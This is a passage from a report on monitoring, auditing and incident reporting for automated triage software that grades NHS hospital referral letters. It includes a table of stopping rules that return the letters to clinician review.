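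Patients can also go untracked when their data moves between systems. NHS England has a dashboard that shows how quickly hospitals answer advice requests, but it has "blind spots" when a hospital moves the data into its own patient record or uses another company's system. The dashboard also could not show which referrals had ended in advice alone, so staff had to count these by hand. NHS England plans to make that information available.

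A trust can fix some of this locally by creating its own incident category for automated triage, giving GPs a short form with a field for the referral number, and filing the national report for them. HSSIB found that trusts had already filed several reports on behalf of general practice.

If the software is a medical device, its manufacturer also has duties under the monitoring rules that took effect in June 2025. It must have a surveillance plan proportionate to the device's risk, report a serious threat to public health within two days, and report some other serious incidents within ten, according to Digital Health's *MHRA issues guidance on medical device surveillance regulation* (2025). Burges Salmon's *New MHRA guidance on incoming UK post-market surveillance regime* states that the deadline for reporting an expected serious decline in a patient's health is now 15 days instead of 30.

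An incident can be reportable even if the device does not injure the patient directly. Cripps' *Post-market surveillance for medical devices* gives the example of AI that misses an abnormality and delays a diagnosis. MHRA's *Identifying adverse incidents for Software as a Medical Device* describes indirect harm as the most probable result of an incident involving software. But the manufacturer may never learn that a patient waited too long unless the trust reports it, so the contract should require both sides to share what they find. Liu and colleagues recommend reporting near misses as well, because another hospital may lack the safeguard that prevented harm.

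### Who should audit, and who should see the results

The clinician responsible for the software in each specialty should run the weekly checks. People who did not build or choose the software should run the pre-launch test and a full annual audit, with clinicians from another trust grading some of the letters. The supplier should help explain mistakes but should not choose the sample or set the pass mark.

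Such auditors may be hard to find because, as Liu and colleagues note, the work combines clinical and computing skills that medical courses don't usually teach together. The dermatology paper leaves open whether manufacturers, hospitals, national bodies or outside auditors should do the auditing. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* reports that 58.1% of American hospitals in a national sample monitored AI after installing it in 2024, and that most of those did not check continuously for drift.

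Trusts may be able to adapt parts of a monitoring framework that Shaw, Marjanovic and colleagues plan to produce by the end of January 2027 (*The Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Triage and Navigation*, 2026). The framework will cover patients' first contact with the NHS, not hospital referral letters.

The trust's board, its consultants and local GPs should see every full audit, including the results for each patient group. So should other trusts that use the same product, because they may have the same fault. The public should get a plain summary with the number of letters checked, the mistakes found and the uncertainty. Skin Analytics, which makes DERM, already publishes summary results from its own monitoring in *Over 230,000 patients assessed across the UK*. The national commission on AI in healthcare also recommended continuous monitoring and public access to safety information,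 according to Pathology in Practice's *Report sets out blueprint to accelerate safe AI adoption in UK healthcare*.

### What should bring the clinicians back

A trust could start with these stopping rules and adjust them to its own specialties before launch:

| Finding | Response |
|---|---|
| An event on the "never" list | Stop all automated decisions that day |
| A planted emergency graded routine | Restore the last version that passed, or have clinicians read every letter |
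| Serious harm to a patient whom the software under-triaged | Clinicians read all similar letters, old and new, while the trust investigates |
| The upper limit for missed patients is above the clinicians' own figure from the parallel run | Clinicians read every letter in that specialty |
| A larger sample confirms that the software misses one patient group more often | Clinicians read that group's letters, without making those patients wait longer |
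| A drift alarm that nobody can explain within five working days | Clinicians read every letter the alarm covers |
| Missed audits, or decisions that the auditors cannot reconstruct | Stop until the trust has fixed the problem |

The rule on missed patients uses the upper limit so that a small sample counts against the software. If the trust can't read enough letters to bring the limit down, it has not shown that the software is safe enough to use without human review.

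Restoring human review requires enough clinicians to read the letters. The invented hospital receives about 8,300 a month, which at five minutes each is nearly 700 hours of reading, or the work of more than four full-time clinicians. Liu and colleagues warn that suddenly withdrawing a system can itself cause harm, and here it could leave thousands of letters unread. The trust should therefore keep a rota of clinicians who can take over, and rehearse the switch at least once a year. Regularly reading letters for audit would also keep these clinicians in practice.
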